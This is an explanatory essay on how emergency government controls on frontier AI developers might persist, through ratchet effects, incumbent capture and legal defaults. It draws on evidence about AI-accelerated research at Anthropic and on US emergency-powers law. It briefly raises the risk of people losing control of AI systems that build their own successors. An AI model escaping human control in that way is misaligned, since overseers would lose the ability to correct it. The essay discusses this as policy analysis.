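# Incumbent capture and the persistence of emergency controls on AI developers

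## What emergency controls on AI developers are, and why they might last

An emergency control on an AI developer is a restriction that a government imposes quickly to meet a danger it calls exceptional, whether or not it formally declares a national emergency. For example, a company's AI systems might begin to do much of the work of building their successors. If officials decide that nobody can check the results fast enough, the government might order the company to stop training its next model. A year later, the order might still be in force even though the danger has passed or proved smaller than officials feared. Depending on the law, a minister, an agency, a legislature or a court may have the power to lift it, but may not want to.

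In June 2026 the United States restricted two models made by the AI company Anthropic, but the control ended after eighteen days. The argument that a later control might last longer draws on two older ideas. The ratchet effect occurs when government power grows in a crisis and afterwards falls back only part of the way. Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator is steered towards the interests of a regulated firm or other organised group and away from the public's.

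In AI, the two ideas combine when a crisis produces a control that harms incumbents (firms already established in the market) less than entrants (firms trying to get into the market or catch up with the leaders). Once incumbents find this, they help to keep the control. Security agencies that administer it may have their own reasons to keep it, and so may licensing bodies, the agencies or approved private organisations whose permission a firm needs before it may act.

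### The kinds of control

Most proposals concern frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable AI models of their time. The incumbents here are the few companies that train them. Entrants include start-ups and also developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Legislators have already put forward shutdown bills, and California has proposals of its own, but the main instruments are easier to grasp in general form:

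- A shutdown order tells a developer to stop training a model or to stop running it. Against one leading firm, it gives rivals time to catch up; against the whole industry, it leaves the leaders selling the best models that already exist.
- An export licence requirement obliges a developer to get permission before foreign customers or foreign nationals can have a model. A large company can screen its customers, whereas an open-weight developer cannot know who downloads its files, so for that developer the requirement may amount to a ban on publishing.
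- Under pre-release review, a government office or an approved evaluator tests each model before the public gets it. The cost per model is much the same for a firm with a billion users as for one with a thousand, though a delay of some weeks may hurt the leader more.
- An operating licence is a standing permission to develop or run models above a certain size or capability. Firms that hold one from the start are behind an entry barrier, a cost or rule that newcomers must overcome and that established firms have already met or escape.
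- A cap on automated research limits how much of its development work a firm may hand to AI systems. It takes most from the firm that automates most, usually an incumbent, but a late cap also denies followers the method by which the leader got ahead.

None of these instruments favours incumbents in every form. Much depends on the rule's timing, whom it covers, and how much money the firms have. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus required in the United States before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026). A firm with that much money can absorb a review fee or a slow licence application that would put a start-up out of business.

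### Automated AI research and the evidence of November 2026

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of developing better AI systems. It is usually called recursive self-improvement when each generation speeds up the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves that term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached that point and may never reach it. It describes a gradual handover, in which its staff first wrote everything themselves, then copied snippets from chatbots, then let coding agents edit whole files. Now agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

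A government might want to restrict the use of AI to do AI research for two reasons. Faster research brings dangerous abilities sooner and leaves less time to test for them. People might also lose control of systems that build their own successors, a risk that Anthropic itself raises.

Until late 2026, outsiders had little information beyond what the companies chose to publish. That changed on 5 November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that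 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The published part of the case relies on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number, which Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Bot Mutiny reports that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of running the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

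METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The assessment is therefore evidence that AI is strongly speeding up work that humans still direct. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year.

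*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of each, so improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast on the same compute takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates today's figure at 10, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic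 staff informally report.

These numbers are rough, but they bear on who would fight a cap. Cotra estimates that a lab without any AI assistance would have about a tenth of its effective research labour. By Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without automated research and would slow down only if the whole industry did. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that in June the company had wanted AI labs, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. These positions are compatible, since a firm can sincerely want a limit on everyone and still resist one that binds only itself.

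Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also sets a threshold for this danger. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the gain plausibly comes from automation rather than extra compute or other inputs. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one judgement concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's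 research.

Thresholds of this kind are obvious candidates for triggering a government control, but this one would be awkward to use. An expectation is enough to meet it, so a year in which nothing went wrong would not clearly show that it was no longer met. Experts can also disagree about when it was met. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

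Developers can also control what evidence outsiders see. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a safety reason, because a method that speeds up one lab would also speed up less careful ones, but a firm guarding a trade secret would want the same redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An official deciding whether to renew a control would also depend on companies for evidence unless the law gave the government its own access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) urges Congress to get that access by subpoena, following a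 suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper.

### Three explanations for a control that lasts

If a control imposed on this sort of evidence were still in force years later, the simplest explanation would be that the danger had continued, so the control was still needed and lifting it would be a mistake. This is easy to believe for automated research because the systems keep improving. A control that looked severe when officials imposed it might look mild by its first renewal.

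A control may also last because its legal default is to continue if nobody acts. It can then outlive the emergency that prompted it even if nobody supports it, because legislators have other business and the few firms it harms may be unable to get a repeal onto the agenda. A sunset clause reverses the default by ending the power on a set date unless someone renews it, so the same inattention lets the control lapse.

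The remaining explanation is that someone gains from the control. The beneficiary might be an incumbent that the rule shields from competition, an agency whose staff and authority depend on it, or a licensing body funded by fees. This is capture only if the control would have lapsed, loosened, or taken a different shape without the beneficiary's involvement. A company may also profit from a rule that it never asked for and that the public needs anyway.

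Each explanation leads one to expect different things when the control comes up for renewal.

| If the control lasts because | Who lobbies | Evidence offered at renewal | Differences between firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| the danger continues | People with no stake in the market argue for keeping it; restricted firms mostly ask for relief | New tests and incidents involving current models, open to outside checking where secrecy allows | They follow risk: equally dangerous models face equal rules, whoever owns them |
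| the law continues it by default | Hardly anyone on either side, apart from the firms that still feel it | Little or none; officials repeat the original finding, or no review takes place | They are leftovers from the day the rule began, such as a named company or an outdated size limit |
| someone gains | The beneficiaries defend it; entrants and open-weight developers object | Old findings, or claims that come mainly from the beneficiary | Exemptions, fees or thresholds spare the beneficiary with no matching difference in risk |

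These signs are less conclusive in practice than they look in a table. A leading lab that lobbies to keep a control may believe in the danger, and may know more about it than anyone outside. Secret evidence can be sound; METR's central conclusion rests partly on material that the public cannot see. Strict rules for incumbents and light ones for small firms may exist only because the incumbents have the most capable models. This pattern is evidence against capture by those incumbents, but an agency or licensing body may still be keeping the rule to serve its own interests.

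How long a control has lasted is the weakest evidence of capture. A restriction may last ten years because there were good reasons to keep it throughout, and one that a firm captured in its first week may still end within months if the government changes. A long duration is a reason to look for capture, but establishing it requires evidence about who acted to keep the control and what would have happened if they hadn't.

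More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A government might halt automated research at the leading labs for a good reason and set no end date, because nobody is thinking about one in a crisis. The labs hire compliance staff, learn the procedure and build their plans around it, while would-be rivals cannot raise money without a permit. By the time someone proposes repeal, the firms that once fought the control may support it, and part of the original danger may remain. The useful question is then how much of the control the remaining danger would justify if nobody gained from the control and it needed a fresh vote to continue.

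## The ratchet argument: how crises enlarge government power

The idea of a ratchet effect is much older than any proposal to control AI. Scholars have tested it mostly on wars and depressions, because those leave decades of records. The best-known version is in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the American economic historian Robert Higgs argued that a run of national crises eroded the traditional limits on the US federal government during the twentieth century, and that part of the power the government gained in each crisis remained after the crisis passed.

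Higgs wrote about government as a whole, whereas a control on AI developers is one power over one industry. His account is still relevant because it gives reasons why a power might outlast the crisis that led to it, and readers can check whether those reasons apply to a particular control.

### Higgs's five stages

Higgs (1985), in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, divided a crisis episode into five stages. In normal times government grows at a steady rate, then it expands suddenly when a crisis comes. It stays near its peak for a while, a stage Higgs calls maturity. During retrenchment, after the crisis passes, government shrinks, often by a lot. Normal growth then resumes, but from a higher level than the old path would have reached by then.

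Higgs insisted on four conditions, though he allowed other details to vary, such as whether government shrinks more slowly than it grew. First, the expansion has to be large. Second, the retrenchment has to be real, so a government that never gives anything up does not fit the pattern. Third, the retrenchment has to be incomplete, leaving government larger than it would have been had it kept growing along its old path. Fourth, that gap has to last, presumably until another crisis comes. Higgs called this last condition critical. If the old path eventually caught up, the crisis would have had only a temporary effect.

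Higgs meant the ratchet to describe growth in government's authority over decisions that people used to make for themselves, rather than growth in its spending. A state that fights a war by hiring more soldiers at market wages is spending more on something it already did. If it conscripts the soldiers, or takes raw materials instead of buying them, it gains authority. An order to stop training an AI model also extends that authority, although it costs the Treasury almost nothing.

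### Why power grows in a crisis

Higgs questioned the common assumption that governments need new powers in a crisis, since a government could in principle raise taxes and pay for whatever it needs. Part of his explanation for why they take new powers is that voters want immediate action and accept less debate. Few people outside government know enough to judge the danger or draw up their own plan, and consultation takes time. In 1932 Felix Frankfurter, who later joined the Supreme Court, complained that people were treating any plea for deliberation over emergency measures as obstruction. This impatience gives officials more room than usual to follow their own judgement, whether their motives are noble or selfish.

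The rest of the answer is that commands hide a policy's cost better than taxes do. Support for a policy falls as people notice what it costs them, and taxes are the easiest cost to notice because each household can see its own bill. A conscript who earns less than a volunteer would demand is in effect paying a tax, but no budget records it. Higgs considered two other reasons why a democracy might get away with taking resources by command. Citizens might be unable to resist the government's force, or the burden might fall on people with little political influence. He found concealment more plausible than either.

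This explanation only partly applies to AI. If a government halted a training run, most of the people who lost out because medicines or products arrived later would never know. But the developer would know its own losses quite well, and a company with Anthropic's money can make sure Congress hears about them. The hidden losses are more likely to fall on customers, or on start-ups that never open.

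### Why it does not fall all the way back

By the end of a crisis, people have had time to learn the drawbacks of emergency controls. When the controls survive anyway, many scholars attribute this to the interests of the agencies that run them and the groups those agencies serve. An agency's experts may also be the only people who know enough to judge whether its programme is worth keeping.

Higgs accepted this explanation but thought it too narrow. An agency's wish to survive does not explain why, after a crisis, courts may read the constitution differently and legislatures may pass statutes that bind private firms directly. He also doubted that voters are simply ignorant of who benefits. An ambitious politician can make a name by exposing a wasteful subsidy, so if none does, perhaps most voters do not mind it.

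His own explanation was that crises change what people believe about government, and he compared this with technology. Producers who use a machine get better at using it, which makes them less likely to go back to the old method. In the same way, officials who run an economy by command improve their allocation rules and their ways of settling disputes, so the controls become less irritating. Meanwhile, hardly anyone is learning how to make a market cope with the same problem. Citizens notice that the disasters opponents predicted have not happened. For example, elections still take place on schedule even though the government allocates rubber. Some people also find good careers under the controls. Measures that people first accepted as a temporary evil come to look tolerable, or even useful.

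A licensing system for AI models could follow the same pattern. After a few years, the reviewers would be quicker and the forms shorter, and nobody would have had much practice at managing the risk without a licence. Higgs admitted that people could also learn the opposite lesson, because controls that work badly give their opponents new examples. He left historians to determine which influence had been stronger in American history.

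### The main American cases

*Crisis and Leviathan* deals mainly with the two world wars and the Great Depression. In the 1985 paper, Higgs traced several measures from one of these crises to the next.

One of them concerned gold. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president regulate or prohibit dealings in gold and foreign exchange, and Woodrow Wilson used it to ban gold exports without a licence. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt relied on the same act to close the country's banks, the first step in taking the United States off the gold standard. During the depression of the 1890s, by contrast, President Grover Cleveland's administration had stayed on gold despite heavy political damage. Higgs hypothesized that the wartime restrictions had made influential people readier to accept the later ones.

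Labour law followed a similar course. During the First World War, the War Labor Board supported workers' right to organise and bargain collectively, because strikes would have held up war production. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 granted the same rights. After the Supreme Court struck that act down in 1935, Senator Robert Wagner got Congress to include these rights in the National Labor Relations Act. The provisions were nearly identical, and Higgs thought this was no coincidence.

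The railways show both the retrenchment and what it left behind. In 1916 Congress headed off a national rail strike with the Adamson Act, which in effect raised railway workers' pay. The Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four. The federal government ran the railways from 1918 to 1920 and then gave them up, but the law of 1920 left a Railway Labor Board to mediate disputes. The Adamson Act ruling also survived as a precedent, which Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes drew on in the 1930s when the court upheld Minnesota's emergency relief for mortgage debtors. He reasoned that an emergency creates no new power but may be the occasion for using an existing one.

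In each case, something from one crisis reappeared in a later one, but it is harder to show that the later measure depended on the earlier one. Roosevelt might have found another legal basis for closing the banks, and Congress might have protected unions without a wartime model. Higgs presented these links largely as hypotheses and listed the hearings, votes and private papers that historians would need to search to test them.

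The severe depression of the 1890s did not lead to a New Deal, which is hard to explain with any simple version of the theory. Higgs answers that the ratchet has worked fully only since the Progressive Era, the reform period of the early twentieth century, when Americans became more willing to let government act. Garrett, Kozak and Rhine also compared the 1890s with the 1930s, and they question the common view that the Great Depression itself started the growth of the federal government. On both accounts, the effect of a crisis depends on what people already believe when it begins.

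### How to measure a ratchet

The ratchet is the level after the crisis minus the level that earlier growth would have produced by the same date:

ratchet = L_T − L_0 × (1 + g)^T

L_0 is the level when the crisis begins, g is the yearly growth rate before it, and L_T is the level T years later, once things have settled down.

For example, suppose that an index of government power stands at 100 and, without a crisis, would grow by 2% a year to reach 110.4 after five years. A crisis pushes it to 180, and by the end of the fifth year it has settled at 125. The ratchet is 125 − 110.4 = 14.6. This is less than the total rise of 25 because government would have grown anyway, and the peak of 180 is not part of the calculation.

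A different assumption about earlier growth changes the answer a lot:

| Assumed growth per year | Level expected after five years | Ratchet if the index settles at 125 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0 | 25.0 |
| 1% | 105.1 | 19.9 |
| 2% | 110.4 | 14.6 |
| 3% | 115.9 | 9.1 |
| 4% | 121.7 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 127.6 | −2.6 |

At about 4.6%, there is no ratchet. Two researchers could therefore agree on every figure since the crisis began and still disagree about whether a ratchet occurred, if they drew the pre-crisis trend from different years.

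The growth rate afterwards also matters. If the index keeps growing by 2% a year from 125, it will stay about 13% above the old path. If growth slows to 1%, the old path will catch up in between twelve and thirteen years, and the episode will count as temporary under Higgs's fourth condition.

Higgs also suggested that the old trend may be the wrong comparison. Some scholars think high wartime taxes accustomed people to paying for the welfare state that followed. If so, government growth might have slowed without the wars, in which case the formula underestimates the ratchet.

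AI controls have too short a history to project how they would have developed without an emergency. Governments were already writing rules for AI before any emergency, so a licence requirement that outlasts one may be something they would have introduced a few years later anyway.

### Tests on spending data

The classic study is *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), in which the economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman assembled figures for British government spending from 1890 to 1955. Real spending per head peaked in each world war and then settled at a higher level than before the war, which they called the displacement effect. They argued that voters have fairly stable ideas about how much tax is tolerable and that a war shifts those ideas, which is close to what Higgs later wrote about ideology.

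In the chapter *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*, Peacock and Wiseman checked whether war costs alone explained the plateaus. At 1900 prices, the government spent £5.9 per head in 1910, £12.2 in 1928 and £23.8 in 1950. They subtracted debt interest, war pensions and compensation for war damage, and then all defence spending. That left £3.9, £6.8 and £15.5 for the same years, and they still saw a displacement around each war.

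That result also depends on the trend. The civilian remainder grew by about 3.4% a year between 1890 and 1910. At that rate it would have reached £7.1 by 1928, slightly more than the actual figure. Between 1920 and 1938 it grew by about 3.6% a year, a rate that would have taken it to £14.9 in 1950, not far below the actual £15.5. Total spending in 1928 was about £3 per head above its own pre-war path, but debt interest had risen by £3 since 1910. These rough sums use only a handful of years, but they suggest that civilian spending was rising steeply before the First World War and mostly stayed on that path. The ratchet looks large only if one expects civilian spending to have grown no faster than the economy, which was growing by less than 1% a year per head.

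Rasler and Thompson's *War Making and State Making* (1985) covered more countries and longer periods, using spending and tax records up to about 1980 for Britain (from 1700), the United States (from 1792), France (from 1815) and Japan (from 1878). They used a Box-Tiao intervention model, which estimates how a series moves based on its own past and then tests whether an event shifted it temporarily or permanently. The largest conflicts, which they call global wars, tended to raise spending and taxes abruptly and permanently, while most other wars between states had only temporary effects. Even a war, therefore, often produces no ratchet, and the permanent increases followed crises that disrupted a whole society.

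Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, found that only the First World War and the Great Depression had left clear ratchets in US federal spending since 1800. The Civil War and the Second World War also appeared to have left ratchets until Holcombe adjusted for war-related spending and for serial correlation, the tendency of each year's budget to resemble the previous year's, which makes even a passing shock take time to fade. The two remaining ratchets fell close to a general change in the growth rate of federal spending early in the twentieth century, and Holcombe concluded that the real puzzle was why government grew so much faster in that century than in the one before. This is a serious problem for the ratchet theory, though a defender could answer that the crises caused the change in trend. It is hard to tell from two episodes close together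 in one country.

Smaller shocks may also have lasting effects. Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2004), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, studied OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1975 to 1998. Government spending rose as a share of GDP in recessions and fell back only partly in the expansions that followed. In an earlier working paper with the same title, they estimated the long-run effect at about 2% of GDP. The initial rise is partly arithmetic, since the share goes up when GDP falls even if spending does not change, so the partial return is better evidence of a ratchet. Novak (2025), in *Endogenous Ratcheting*, argues that the ratchet holds for recent crises and attributes it to a mixture of interests and ideas.

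Sweden is a common counterexample, because it stayed out of both world wars and still built a large state. A reply to the economist Tyler Cowen's use of the case, in a 2014 discussion on the website Econlib, was that Sweden lived through the crises without fighting in the wars. It added that the trend in the size of Sweden's government changed in the 1930s, and that government shrank only partly after the Second World War. That may be right, but it broadens Higgs's theory. If a neighbour's war counts as a crisis, almost every country has had one, and it is difficult to find a case that would count against the theory.

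### Powers that do not show up in budgets

Higgs thought most of these tests missed the point. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he complained that economists kept treating his theory as one about spending, when he had always included the scope and power of government, for which there is no convenient data set. Others had dismissed the theory because it did not fit every country and period, which he had never claimed it would. His example of an effect that no budget series would reveal came from a biography of Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. Wartime service gave a generation of lawyers and academics contacts and "a taste for power", and they influenced American foreign policy for decades afterwards.

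Spending can overstate or understate government power. Interest on war debt raised British spending for years without giving officials any new authority. Conscription is a drastic power, but it reduces spending by letting a government pay soldiers less. If Higgs is right that governments use commands to hide costs, the budget will understate their power most when they rely most heavily on commands. In an article on federal growth in the 1920s, Holcombe made a related concession that counting regulation casts doubt on the usual picture of a nearly static government in the nineteenth century.

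For AI controls, the use of spending as the measure matters more than the choice of statistical method. An export licence requirement needs some officials and a form, and it could close a foreign market to a developer without changing federal spending enough for Holcombe's method to detect. The spending results, whether positive or negative, are therefore weak evidence about whether such a requirement would last.

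But Higgs's defence makes the theory harder to test. If the important legacies don't show up in statistics, historians have to pick them out, and someone who already believes in the ratchet will tend to remember the powers that survived. A fairer test would list every power a government took in a crisis, including those that lapsed within a year, and count how many were still in use a decade later. It would also have to compare these powers with ordinary laws from the same period, because most laws last a long time whether or not an emergency produced them.

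### Posner and Vermeule's criticism

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule criticised the ratchet argument on different grounds. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, civil libertarians warned that if courts let the president stretch the constitution in an emergency, the presidency would keep some of the extra power each time. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) replied that nobody had given a convincing mechanism for this. Such a mechanism would have to let power rise in an emergency but keep it from falling later. General inertia is not enough, because it should also have held back the original expansion.

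Posner and Vermeule also thought that the theory made implausible assumptions about the people who consent to emergency powers. If voters and legislators could see that such powers tend to stick, they would presumably refuse some of them or attach time limits. They added that technology and population were more likely explanations for the long rise of executive power, and that believers in the ratchet overlook opposite trends, such as the growth of individual rights. Governments do give up powers, as the United States did when it deregulated airlines and trucking and loosened export controls on encryption.

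The two authors returned to their case against the ratchet in their book *Terror in the Balance*. *Foolish Deference*, a largely critical review from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, calls that case cogent but accuses them of sleight of hand elsewhere in the book.

Posner and Vermeule also argued that crises teach people things. Mark Tushnet had suggested that an emergency can provide new information and loosen the political constraints on officials. *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004) agreed with both points but objected to his gloomy view of the results. The 2001 attacks revealed that airline security had wrongly assumed that hijackers would not kill themselves and could not fly the plane, so stricter security afterwards could simply be a response to better information. The paper also credited American emergencies with social security, votes for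 women and the end of slavery.

Higgs had already offered one mechanism in 1985, that living under controls changes people's beliefs. Posner and Vermeule were wary of such arguments, in which people come to want whatever they have grown used to, and pointed out that an emergency can also break habits. For instance, American industry's need for women workers during the Second World War had large effects on relations between the sexes after the war.

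A simpler mechanism needs no change of beliefs. If changing the law is hard in ordinary times and easier in an emergency, whatever legislators pass in an emergency will tend to survive until the next time change is easy. If people in emergencies mostly ask government to do more, its power will rise in steps. This answers the objection about inertia, because the emergency weakens inertia only for a while. The Mercatus Center's policy brief *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* supports the persistence half of this argument, observing that formal changes tend to become entrenched however hastily legislators made them. Some US national emergencies have themselves stayed in force for decades.

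Posner and Vermeule come close to accepting this mechanism in their 2004 article. They describe emergencies as moments that unsettle an entrenched status quo, and nearly all their examples of good changes are ones that lasted. One of them, labour regulation, is also among Higgs's main cases. Posner and Vermeule plainly disagree with Higgs about whether such changes were good, but much less about whether crises can leave permanent ones. The remaining part of the 2003 objection is that the direction of change is not fixed. A government could also extend rights or abolish an old control in an emergency, and the mechanism would then preserve that change instead.

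Vermeule (2008) later framed the question more usefully, arguing that executives usually do gain authority in an emergency and that the real issue is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. That test needs a different baseline from Higgs's. In the invented example, government power settled 14.6 points above its old path. If the crisis had revealed a danger that justified a level of 120, 5 of those points would be excess. If it justified 130, the government would have kept too little power, even though the ratchet was the same size.

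The two measures could also give different results for an AI control. Suppose pre-release review would not have existed without a crisis, and reviewers then kept finding dangerous faults in new models. The review would be a ratchet by Higgs's measure, but it might not be excessive by Vermeule's test.

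## How the law keeps an emergency in force

Under a 1976 American law, each new national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have still kept one emergency in force since 1979 and dozens of others for years. The rules for ending an emergency matter to the ratchet argument because they affect how hard it is to take a power back, regardless of what voters and officials have come to believe.

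Declaring a national emergency lets the president use powers that Congress has already written into other statutes. The declaration does little until the president uses one of those powers to impose a particular control, such as freezing a foreign government's assets. Either the declaration or the control can end first. If the declaration does, officials can keep the control in place by finding another law to support it.

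### The four emergencies of 1973

Franklin Roosevelt declared a national emergency in March 1933 and used the Trading with the Enemy Act to close the banks. Congress then amended the Act so that presidents could use it in peacetime emergencies. In December 1950, during the Korean War, Harry Truman declared another emergency over "communist imperialism". Neither declaration had an end date, and no law required anyone to reconsider them.

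Senators took an interest in emergency powers after Richard Nixon sent troops into Cambodia in 1970 and justified the funding with a Civil War-era supply law, as Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers (2026) recount in *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks*. The Senate believed that Truman's emergency was the only one in force and set up a special committee to study what would happen if it ended. The committee found four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Little, writing for History.com, lists the other three as Roosevelt's bank emergency and two of Nixon's. Nixon had declared one over a postal strike in 1970 and the other over currency and trade in 1971. About 470 provisions of federal law gave the president extra powers during an emergency.

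The postal strike lasted about a week. The 1971 emergency came with a 10% surcharge on many imports, which Nixon dropped in less than five months. Both emergencies were still in force years later, which makes them clear examples of persistence by legal default. However, they preserved the president's access to emergency powers, not the surcharge itself.

Congress responded with the *National Emergencies Act* (1976), which 388 representatives supported and President Gerald Ford signed. The act ended the powers that rested on the old declarations, effective two years later, and set rules for new declarations. In terms of the ratchet argument, this was a real retrenchment, although it came 43 years after Roosevelt's declaration.

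### From declaration to termination

Under the Act, a president who declares an emergency must send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Before using any emergency power, the president must name the statute that grants it. The Act does not define an emergency.

Most declarations also invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which requires the president to find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then block or prohibit many kinds of transaction involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest.

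An emergency ends on its anniversary unless, within the preceding ninety days, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends that notice to Congress. Renewal requires no new evidence or vote. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, report that some experts consider the renewals a formality. Although an emergency lapses by default, the president, who would lose the powers if it did, can renew it alone.

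Congress was supposed to provide a second check. Every six months, each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that the bill would force members to face the problem periodically. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee did review the Iran emergency twice in 1979–80, under Frank Church, who had helped lead the original inquiry. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting until a member proposed ending an emergency in 2005. Members now treat the rule as allowing a vote if someone asks for one, and the emergency continues if no vote is held.

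The president can end an emergency early by proclamation, and Congress can do so by joint resolution. The Act gives a committee fifteen days to report a resolution and the full chamber three more days to vote, so that opponents cannot block it by delaying the vote. But each chamber can change its own rules, and in 2021 the House voted to suspend this fast procedure for resolutions to end the Covid emergency. The Senate passed two such resolutions in 2022, by 48–47 and 62–36, and the House took up neither.

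### How *INS v. Chadha* raised the bar

The 1976 version of the Act allowed Congress to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass by simple majority and the president does not sign. The Supreme Court ruled this out in 1983, when it held in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress could not use a "legislative veto" to overturn executive decisions without presenting its own decision to the president. Two years later Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

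Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, thought it would make little practical difference. He argued that if majorities in Congress wanted to end an emergency and the president disagreed, either kind of resolution would lead to an impasse. This was true only because *Chadha* had already taken away the concurrent resolution's legal force. Under the original design, the majorities could have ended the emergency over the president's objection.

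Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If everyone votes, the numbers are:

House: 2/3 × 435 = 290

Senate: 2/3 × 100 = 66.7, so 67

A president can keep an emergency in force with the support of either 146 representatives or 34 senators. Under the 1976 rules, the president would have had to prevent a simple majority in one chamber, which is 218 votes in the House or 51 in the Senate.

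The difference mattered in 2019. On 15 February, President Donald Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to spend defence money on barriers there. Congress voted twice to end it, and he vetoed both resolutions. The last two columns of the table show what a two-thirds majority would have required in each vote, although only the override votes legally needed one.

| Date in 2019 | Vote | For–against | Two-thirds of those voting | Short by |
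|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | House, to end the emergency | 245–182 | 285 | 40 |
| 14 March | Senate, to end the emergency | 59–41 | 67 | 8 |
| 26 March | House, to override the veto | 248–181 | 286 | 38 |
| 25 September | Senate, to end the emergency | 54–41 | 64 | 10 |
| 27 September | House, to end the emergency | 236–174 | 274 | 38 |
| 17 October | Senate, to override the veto | 53–36 | 60 | 7 |

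Those who wanted to end the emergency won between 56% and 60% of the vote every time. If concurrent resolutions had still been legally binding, the February and March votes would have ended it after 27 days. That assumes members would have voted the same way had the result been final. Some members of the president's party may have found it easier to oppose him because they knew he could veto the resolution.

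Trump kept the border emergency in force despite two majority votes in Congress to end it, although Justice Robert Jackson had once suggested that a president facing enough opposition to pass a concurrent resolution would probably change policy anyway. Joe Biden ended the emergency when he took office in January 2021. Electing a new president would be less useful against a control that presidents of both parties wanted to keep.

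### The emergencies that last longest

Casey and colleagues report that presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA by 1 September 2025, and that 46 were still in force. In January 2024, the figures were 69 and 39. These emergencies often last nearly a decade. The total for all national emergencies is slightly higher because a few use other statutes. In April 2022, 37 of the 40 in force cited IEEPA, according to an infographic by Casey and Wilhelm (2022).

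Any total of national emergencies depends on which declarations one counts. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2019), a running list last updated in May 2026, originally left out a declaration made after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 because the declaration did not cite the Act. The list later included it because it had used a power available only in emergencies.

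President Jimmy Carter declared the oldest surviving emergency on 14 November 1979, after Iranian militants took American embassy staff hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every later president has renewed the emergency. The latest renewal in the Brennan Center's January 2026 list is a notice of November 2025. The emergency still has practical effects. In 2019 an American court sentenced an Australian exporter in a case that relied on it, the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time.

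Carter's emergency over Iran has outlived its original cause. The two governments have remained hostile, and by June 2026 the House was voting on the president's war in Iran, so the emergency has not continued simply through neglect. No president had to make a new declaration when the reason for it changed. If Carter's emergency had lapsed in 1981, a later president could have declared another, but would have had to explain the threat again.

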